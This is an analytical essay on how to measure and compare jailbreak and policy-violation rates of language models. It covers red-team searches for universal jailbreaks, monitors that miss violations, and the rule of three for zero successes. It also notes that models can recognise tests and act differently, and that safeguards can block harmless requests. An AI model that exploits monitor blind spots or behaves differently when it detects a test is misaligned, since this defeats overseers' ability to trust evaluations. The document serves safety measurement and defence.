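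Suppose novices hold 9,000 of H's attack conversations and succeed 2% of the time, while experts hold the other 1,000 and succeed 22% of the time. H's developer then halves both success rates. Novices move nine-tenths of their attack conversations to G, where they succeed 10% of the time.

| | G before | G after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack conversations | 1,000 | 9,100 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
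| Violations | 200 | 1,010 | 400 | 119 |
| Success per attack conversation | 20% | 11% | 4% | 6.3% |
| Violations per 100,000 conversations | 2.0 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

H has become twice as hard for every attacker to break, yet its success rate per attack has risen by half because its remaining attackers are mostly experts. G hasn't changed, but its success rate per attack has nearly halved while its violation rate per conversation has grown fivefold. Violations across the two services have almost doubled, from 600 to 1,129. Comparing success rates separately for novices and experts would show what happened to H's safeguards, but neither developer could see the total number of violations on its own.

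### What developers publish

OpenAI has published the most detailed violation rates from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample comes from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from the Enterprise plan, the API and the coding tool Codex. Attackers may well prefer some of the excluded channels, and someone planning a crime has good reason to opt out of sharing data.

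The denominator is assistant turns, or individual model responses. GPT-5.4 had 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. If conversations averaged ten responses and none had more than one violation, 634 per 100,000 conversations would contain a violation. That rate would be lower if some conversations had several violations. The numerator includes all responses that break the policy, whether or not the user was attacking the model, so these are not jailbreak rates.

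OpenAI also forecasts violation rates before a release. It takes past conversations, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about a seventh of GPT-5.4's measured rate, but OpenAI has changed its simulation method considerably and warns that some of its earlier estimates are no longer comparable. It is safer to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 in the same simulation. Sexual content violations rose from 0.05% of turns for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most other categories showed no significant change.

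Both models answer the same conversations, so differences in who uses each model can't affect the result, as with standardisation. The simulation suits jailbreaks less well because the user's messages in a multi-turn attack were responses to the old model, and the attacker can't adapt to the new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's staff. On a matched set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the behaviour is very rare overall and that the results are more useful for judging internal risk than for directly measuring safety in public use.

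Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and over 16 times the 690,000 for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2025). Without the number of active accounts, these counts don't show whether a larger share of users broke the rules. The description of a ban has also widened. In August 2025 it mentioned only the usage policy, while later versions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions.

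Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, since most banned users never appealed.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 harassment, 63.4 per 100,000 | Responses that an automated grader marks as violations | Sampled ChatGPT responses |
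| GPT-5.6 Sol harassment, 8.6 per 100,000 | Simulated responses marked as violations | Responses regenerated in past GPT-5.5 conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra, 53% fewer serious flags | Flags in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol's flags on matched tasks |
| Claude accounts banned, 11.4 million | Bans for any breach of policy or terms | Nothing |

Outsiders without access to private conversations can run the same kind of simulation on public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) regenerated the last response in roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates differed from OpenAI's production rates by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones but usually too coarse to rank successive models,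 since the rates for most categories of disallowed content changed by less than a factor of three from one GPT-5 model to the next.

### Violations that the monitor misses

A violation reaches the user only if the safeguards fail to stop it. If the developer searches its logs with the classifier it used as a safeguard, at the same threshold, it will find none of these violations, because the classifier has already passed them all. A monitor trained on similar data may find a few. Suppose 1,000 violations get through on each of two models. One developer's monitor resembles its safeguard and finds 100, while the other developer built its monitor separately and finds 600. The first model looks safer because its developer found a sixth as many violations, although the same number reached users on both.

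Epidemiologists call this detection bias, which occurs when doctors look harder for a disease in one group than in another, or use a better test. The judge corrections discussed earlier can remove this bias only if the tester measures the monitor's error rates on violations that got past the safeguard. Error rates measured on ordinary harmful text will overstate the monitor's accuracy.

Developers rely on AI to find violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers and reasoning models among the tools that flag accounts and conversations for assessment. In the study of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking graded responses from GPT-5 and its successors. Related models may fail to recognize the same violations, but the study does not measure whether they do.

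Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge every response in their comparison of 15 models from four companies, and they similarly warn that the judge may be "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a bias that OpenAI's models share.

Reviewers can estimate how many violations the monitor missed by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but violations are so rare that the estimate is very imprecise. Suppose reviewers confirm 200 violations among H's flagged conversations, then read 50,000 of the roughly 10 million unflagged ones and find a single violation. This implies about 200 missed violations, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 1,100. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations in which misbehaviour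 is more likely and then correct for the oversampling, which would give a more precise estimate from the same amount of review.

A second way of finding violations can also help estimate the total. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two routes, proactive detection and reports from users. Epidemiologists with two lists of cases use the overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither, a method called capture-recapture. If a monitor finds 200 violations, users report 100, and 50 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 100 / 50 = 400. This assumes the two routes are independent. If blatant violations tend to end up on both lists, the overlap might be 80 and the estimate only 250. Successful attackers also have no reason to report themselves, so the method would probably miss most deliberate jailbreaks.

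### Separate harm from exposure

Outside the companies, most evidence about harm from deployed AI comes from news reports. Jiang and Colditz point out that incident reports without a defined population at risk give neither rates nor valid comparisons. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to supply the missing denominator. It estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, then compares their growth. If exposure is growing, the trend is "mitigating" when harm per exposure is falling and "escalating" when it is growing. If exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when it is not.

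Their main example is US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. To estimate exposure, they start from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They apply this to their estimates of weekly US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they use OpenAI's results on how often its models responded badly to such conversations, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

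| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (relevant conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0-fold |
| Harm (conversations with a bad response) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

The totals are consistent with the inputs, but the paper's final step, "3/1.7 = 0.55", has the fraction upside down. The correct calculation is 1.67/3 = 0.56, so the conclusion that harm per exposure fell by almost half still follows.

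The inputs are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, so the estimated "conversations" are user-weeks, and someone in distress for ten weeks counts ten times. The 0.15% multiplies both harm and exposure, so it doesn't affect the fall in harm per exposure. That fall comes entirely from OpenAI's percentages for bad responses, which are for deliberately challenging conversations. Applying them to all relevant conversations probably makes the harm totals much too high.

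Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating" 9.8%. Their simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although they calculated harm from exposure.

Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into this framework because attackers "declare nothing", in the paper's words, and failed attacks go unreported. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable. A developer that can recognise failed attacks in its own logs is therefore much better placed to estimate attack success than anyone working from the news.

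A companion proposal, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds corrections for reporting delays and media attention. It uses miles driven in California as a stand-in for exposure to self-driving cars, and the number of GitHub stars on eight software tools as a stand-in for exposure to deepfakes. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months. News reports of self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the event, while the median delay for recent deepfake incidents was one day. With long delays, a newly released model would look safer than an old one simply because some of its incidents had not yet reached the database.

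California requires companies to report every self-driving car collision, so Abraham and colleagues could check the news-based AI Incident Database against those reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The two sources put a month in the same phase of risk 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. If news reports track car crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to be a sound basis for ranking models by jailbreaks, which usually leave no visible trace.

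### The case for rates per conversation

Despite these difficulties, a rate per conversation measures how much harm reaches people, which a test cannot. H's users receive 400 forbidden answers a month and G's receive 200, even though H resisted a larger share of attacks. That resistance doesn't reduce the harm done by the answers H does give. The rate also includes the effects of account bans, pricing and the kind of user a product attracts, all of which a developer can change.

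Test results can even move in the opposite direction. Williams and colleagues compared violations in ChatGPT traffic with results on challenging prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These were among the disagreements:

| Models | Type of violation | Per 100,000 responses in use | Share of challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
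| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 to 88.7 | 6.6% to 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 to 15.9 | 2.1% to 2.9% |

The violation rate in deployment rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts showed the right direction in seven of these, and simulated deployment did in 12. Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong were for extremism, where every model scored zero on those prompts.

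Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When a second copy of GPT-5.2 was given transcripts of the model's work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

A change in the rate between releases may not be due to the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between neighbouring models, partly because OpenAI adjusts its systems after launch. Rates per conversation also capture rare disasters poorly. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and would count the same as a single rude message if it did.

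## Decide which safety claims the rates support

A developer whose new model has a lower jailbreak rate than a rival's could describe the result in several ways. The most modest is that attackers succeeded less often in this test, and the most ambitious is that the new model is secure. These are five possible claims, in order of how much evidence they need:

| Claim | What the evidence must add |
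|---|---|
| Attackers succeeded less often in this test | Counts, a stated denominator and a checked judge |
| The model better resists a stated attacker with a stated budget | Equal attackers and budgets, goals sampled from a wider population, an interval for the difference |
| The model produces fewer violations in use | Random samples of real conversations with both models, and the monitor's error rates |
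| The risk from misuse is below a tolerable level | The number of attackers, the severity of what they obtain, how often it leads to harm, and a threshold |
| The model is secure | Grounds for believing that no practical attack will work, including attacks nobody has invented yet |

A later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, model G had fewer violations in use than model H, even though attacks on G succeeded five times as often.

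FAR.AI's count of 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a result of the first kind. It also supports the second claim, but only for an attacker who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool of techniques. Even if we treat the two searches as separate samples, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.1 to 5.9. The counts don't support the third claim, because they don't measure how many people attack either model.

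### From a lower rate to a tolerable risk

A ratio between two models can't show that either is safe enough. Suppose 2,000 people a year try to get help with a serious crime. Of these, 5% succeed with model J and 1% would succeed with model K, and one success in 50 leads to a crime that would not otherwise have happened. The expected numbers of extra crimes are

J: 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2 a year

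K: 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year.

If the public would tolerate one such crime every ten years, both models fail, although K's jailbreak rate is a fifth of J's. If only one success in 500 leads to a crime, K passes with 0.04 crimes a year and J still fails with 0.2. Whether K passes therefore depends on the share of successful jailbreaks that lead to a crime, which no jailbreak test measures.

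The field of estimating those other numbers is still young. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew up an agenda of open questions in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after reviewing five research traditions and holding a workshop with 22 experts. For now, anyone claiming that risk is tolerable should state their assumptions about attackers and harm separately from the measured jailbreak rate, so that readers can substitute their own.

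One practical attack refutes the claim that a model is secure, but no number of failed attacks proves it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists common jailbreak techniques that a model should withstand. Timm and colleagues write that a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the institute found jailbreaks for every system it tested. Some took much longer than others, about five hours for biological misuse compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Those times are good evidence for the second claim and direct evidence against the fifth.

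### What zero successes can show

A test with no successes is the result most likely to be mistaken for proof of security. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

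*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, the rule of thumb applied earlier to FAR.AI's searches. Its limit is slightly too high for small samples. After 10 failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

When no attempts succeed, the upper limit on the success rate depends only on the number of attempts, so it can't be used to rank two models. A tester who stops after 100 failures on one model and 10,000 on another gets limits of 3% and 0.03%, even if the models are identical. A model with no observed successes also isn't always safer than one with a few. Suppose all 300 attempts fail on one model and 3 of 1,000 succeed on another. If the first model's true rate were also 0.3%, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts.

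A judge that misses violations raises the limit. If the judge flags a share TPR of real violations and nobody checks the responses it doesn't flag, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × TPR). A judge that catches only one violation in five makes the limit five times as high.

FAR.AI can't say how many violations its judge misses on the strongest models. To validate the judge, reviewers read 100 responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the developers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They first marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbreaks, none of which the judge had flagged. On a blind second reading, reviewers reversed all five. That left no violations in either model's responses, so reviewers could check the judge for false alarms but not for misses.

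### Which attacks does the limit cover?

The limit applies to the population of attacks the tester sampled from. The 0.3% limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from FAR.AI's random search. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If the search were equally likely to draw each one, 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

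The limit is also much weaker for new kinds of attack. Every combination starts from one of 23 core strategies, the techniques that carry the harmful request. If a model's weakness depends mainly on the core strategy, the test contains only 23 independent trials, and the exact upper limit for the next strategy is about 12%. Even that limit holds only if the next strategy resembles a random draw from the same source. Most of the 23 came from public papers, code repositories and forums, where developers can find them too.

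The 0.3% limit is still valid for the pool itself when combinations share techniques, because the random draws remain independent. The expert's combinations were not randomly sampled, so their 0.6% limit is only a rough guide.

Neither limit covers attacks that repeatedly query the model to find a weakness. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, and acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

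### How zero successes became $14,200

FAR.AI also expresses its result as a cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or Sol at more than $14,000, if one exists, and adds that this "is not a certificate of safety". The calculation, in Appendix B of the technical report, multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × redundancy.

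The number of combinations per success is the number tested divided by the expected number of universal jailbreaks among them. If no jailbreaks are found, this would mean dividing by zero, so Timm and colleagues substitute −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, the same number as in the rule of three. If 1,000 combinations yield no universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have to try at least 1,000/3 ≈ 333 on average to find one.

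In this model, confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts. That is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a combination with the lower rate and an 80% chance of recognising one with the higher rate. Testing 333 combinations in full would take about 34,000 attempts, so $14,200 is roughly 41 cents per attempt.

The figure is a lower limit on the average cost, although the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, a quarter of attackers would find one within 96 tries, for about $4,100 or less.

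The published limit for Fable 5 and Sol also seems to assume an inefficient attacker. FAR.AI models one attacker who tests every combination in full and another who first screens each on eight goals. Screening makes the first jailbreak 5 to 11 times cheaper for Grok and Gemini, but the limit for Fable 5 and Sol is $14,200 for both attackers. If nearly every combination failed the screen, the screening attacker would make about 8 attempts per combination instead of 103, and the formula would give a limit of about $1,100. The conclusion that Fable 5 and Sol are harder to break than Grok and Gemini would still hold, but "over a hundredfold" would be hard to defend.

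The figure is also $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak of them either. The price per attempt differs between the models, so the figure is best read as a shared upper limit on what the test could show, not as an estimate for each model. It would rise to $142,000 if FAR.AI tested ten times as many combinations without success.

The last quantity, redundancy, corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks. Each combination's weight is its estimated chance of passing both the screen and the full test. These weights give two effective counts of working jailbreaks, one that ignores overlap and one that discounts it. Redundancy is the first count divided by the second. In the earlier example, where ten overlapping jailbreaks counted as 1.8, redundancy is 10/1.8, which raises the estimated cost 5.5-fold. Failed combinations have almost no weight, so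 they hardly affect the result. Where nothing succeeded, there are no working jailbreaks to compare, so the correction doesn't change the $14,200 figure.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show that a later test can find jailbreaks after an earlier one found none. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, reports the first test, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered. Nobody found one. In a public demo that Anthropic opened in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions, and four participants got all eight answered. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal, and the other two used several jailbreaks.

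| | First test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Per participant | Under 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Per 1,000 hours | Under 1.0 | 0.27 |

The figures for the first test are upper limits from the rule of three. The demo's results fall within both limits, even if the borderline case counts. A rate of one per 1,000 hours would have produced an average of 3.7 universal jailbreaks in the demo, so the second result did not contradict the first. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours did not show that none would appear in the next 3,000.

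Strictly, though, the results of the first test set no limit on those of the second, because Anthropic had changed the system. The first version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the demo used a version that refused fewer. The questions, prizes and participants also differed. The agreement between the two sets of numbers may be partly luck.

The limit per hour also assumes that a jailbreak is equally likely in every hour of work. Participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each. If finding a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours, as it did in a later test of Anthropic's classifiers, a thousand people who each stop after 16 hours may never find one. Evaluators who report total hours should therefore also report how those hours were distributed among participants, including how long the most persistent attackers worked.

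### Three current scoreboards

Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis each publish a ranking with a different denominator.

Gray Swan ranks 54 models by the "chance of a break within one attempt" on its chemical and biological benchmarks. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's in chemistry (5.7% against 1.4%) and about twice Astra's in biology (6.2% against 2.9%). These results support a claim about a single use of attacks like those in the benchmark. They don't show what would happen after 20 attempts. If attempts were independent and goals equally difficult, the chemical rates after 20 attempts would be 69% for Neon and 25% for Astra, but neither assumption is reliable.

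Gray Swan may also use "attempt" for two things. In its public contests, an attempt is one user message. The benchmarks include multi-turn attacks, each of which presumably counts as one attempt. If so, a 2% rate would represent different amounts of effort in a benchmark and in a contest.

FAR.AI's ranking divides dollars by universal jailbreaks. It supports the claim that Gemini costs more to break than Grok for someone who has FAR.AI's tools and uses fixed, mostly public techniques. It can't rank Fable 5 against Sol, since there were zero successes against either.

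The third ranking, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, measures more than jailbreak resistance. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. Only one of its five evaluations specifically tests adversarial techniques.

Harmless requests are worth counting because a model that refused everything would have a jailbreak rate of zero. Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin", a zone of harmless or low-risk cyber requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Some of the model's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from blocking legitimate users, which a jailbreak rate alone would not show.

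A weighted average of refusals and helpful answers can obscure how often a model complies with harmful requests. Suppose refusals of harmful requests have 70% of the weight and answers to harmless ones have 30%. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90.5. Another that refuses 88% and answers 97% scores 90.7, although it complies with more than twice as many harmful requests (12% against 5%). For readers who care mainly about misuse, the refusal rate by itself is more useful.

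Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This comparison is realistic for a motivated attacker, who can access the models in the same ways. It is less useful to a company choosing between a closed model and a hosted open-weight model with filters.

| Scoreboard | What counts as success | Denominator | Claim it supports |
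|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | A break | One attempt | Better resistance to a single use of similar attacks |
| FAR.AI | A universal jailbreak found (cost is the inverse rate) | Dollars spent searching | Costlier to break with these tools and techniques |
| Artificial Analysis | A harmful request refused or a harmless one answered | Requests of each kind | A better balance of refusing and helping on these requests |

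Each of the three results supports the first or second claim. A buyer could use them to choose between models for a similar purpose, but none estimates violations in use or includes a threshold for tolerable risk.

### Not all violations are equally serious

Developers have started to propose scales that would separate minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones, which an ordinary rate counts equally. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered in July. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November. That system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and is modeled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

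Anthropic's scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and uses four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. The scale rates jailbreak techniques, so a tester would have to adapt it to rate individual violations.

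Each level is meant to be "several times more serious than the last", and how two models rank can depend on the multiple used. Suppose testers find 40 jailbreaks of one model, all at level 1, and 10 of another, eight at level 1 and two at level 4. By count, the first model looks four times as bad. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, a level 4 jailbreak counts as much as 125 at level 1. The weighted totals are then 40 and 258, and the second model looks over six times as bad. If each level is only twice as serious, the totals are 40 and 24, and the first model looks worse again. Since nobody has established the right multiple, publishing the number of jailbreaks at each level is better than publishing a weighted total.

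Severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so finding it then would have been a serious capability gain. Every scanner detects it today, so the same output now rates CJS-0. Two models' jailbreaks are therefore comparable only if reviewers rate them against the tools available on the same date.

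For now, developers often judge severity themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but dispute how severe the findings are. A comparison that uses each developer's own ratings could therefore favor the developer that disputes severity most. Having the same reviewers rate both models' jailbreaks, without knowing which model produced them, would avoid this.

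Severity also depends on how good the help is. Timm and colleagues checked that responses were specific and relevant but did not directly assess their accuracy. They cite earlier evidence that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, and newer research suggesting that this effect disappears in stronger models. A violation by a strong model may therefore be more dangerous than an equally detailed one by a weak model.

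### Attackers can choose the weakest model

A model's jailbreak rate is weak evidence about public safety if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who gets a refusal from one model will probably try others, so overall security depends greatly on the weakest models attackers can use.

Suppose an attacker can try four models that offer equally useful help. The chance of success is 5% on each of the first three and 90% on the fourth. If the results are independent, the attacker succeeds with at least one model

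1 − 0.95³ × 0.10 ≈ 91%

of the time. Making the first three impossible to break would reduce this only to 90%. Halving the fourth model's rate to 45% would reduce it to about 53%.

Some capable models have very weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, including chemical and biological threats. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

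The argument is weaker when models differ in what they can do. If only the strongest model can find a certain kind of software flaw, an attacker gains nothing by switching to a weaker one, so the strongest model's safeguards matter a great deal. Anthropic uses this reasoning for Fable 5, where it tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak, either. Davies reports that capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

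Switching models also takes time and gives several companies a chance to detect the attacker. A business that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for what that chatbot produces, whatever other models would have done, so the rate for its own model is still the right one to use. A government concerned with biological weapons would find it more useful to compare what attackers can obtain with the model on the market with what they could obtain without it.

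### What a published comparison should report

A reader can work out which claim a comparison supports if it includes the following:

- The exact claim, with the population of attack goals, the attacker, the budget and the rule for success, all written down before the test.
- The test dates, model versions, surrounding safeguards and settings. FAR.AI, for example, first screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning level and Gemini at a high one.
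- How the tester recruited attackers or sampled attacks, how skilled the attackers were, and whether they could adapt, share methods or choose their target.
- Total effort on each model in at least two units, including failed searches, and how it was spread across attackers.
- The numbers of goals, attackers, attempts and successes, with the attempt on which each goal broke and the reason each unsuccessful attack ended.
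- The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each model, or a statement that they are unknown.
- An interval that allows for repeated attempts by the same attacker. If there were no successes, the upper limit and the population of attacks it covers.
- The number of violations at each level of severity, rated by the same people on the same date.
- The share of harmless requests that each model refused under the same settings.
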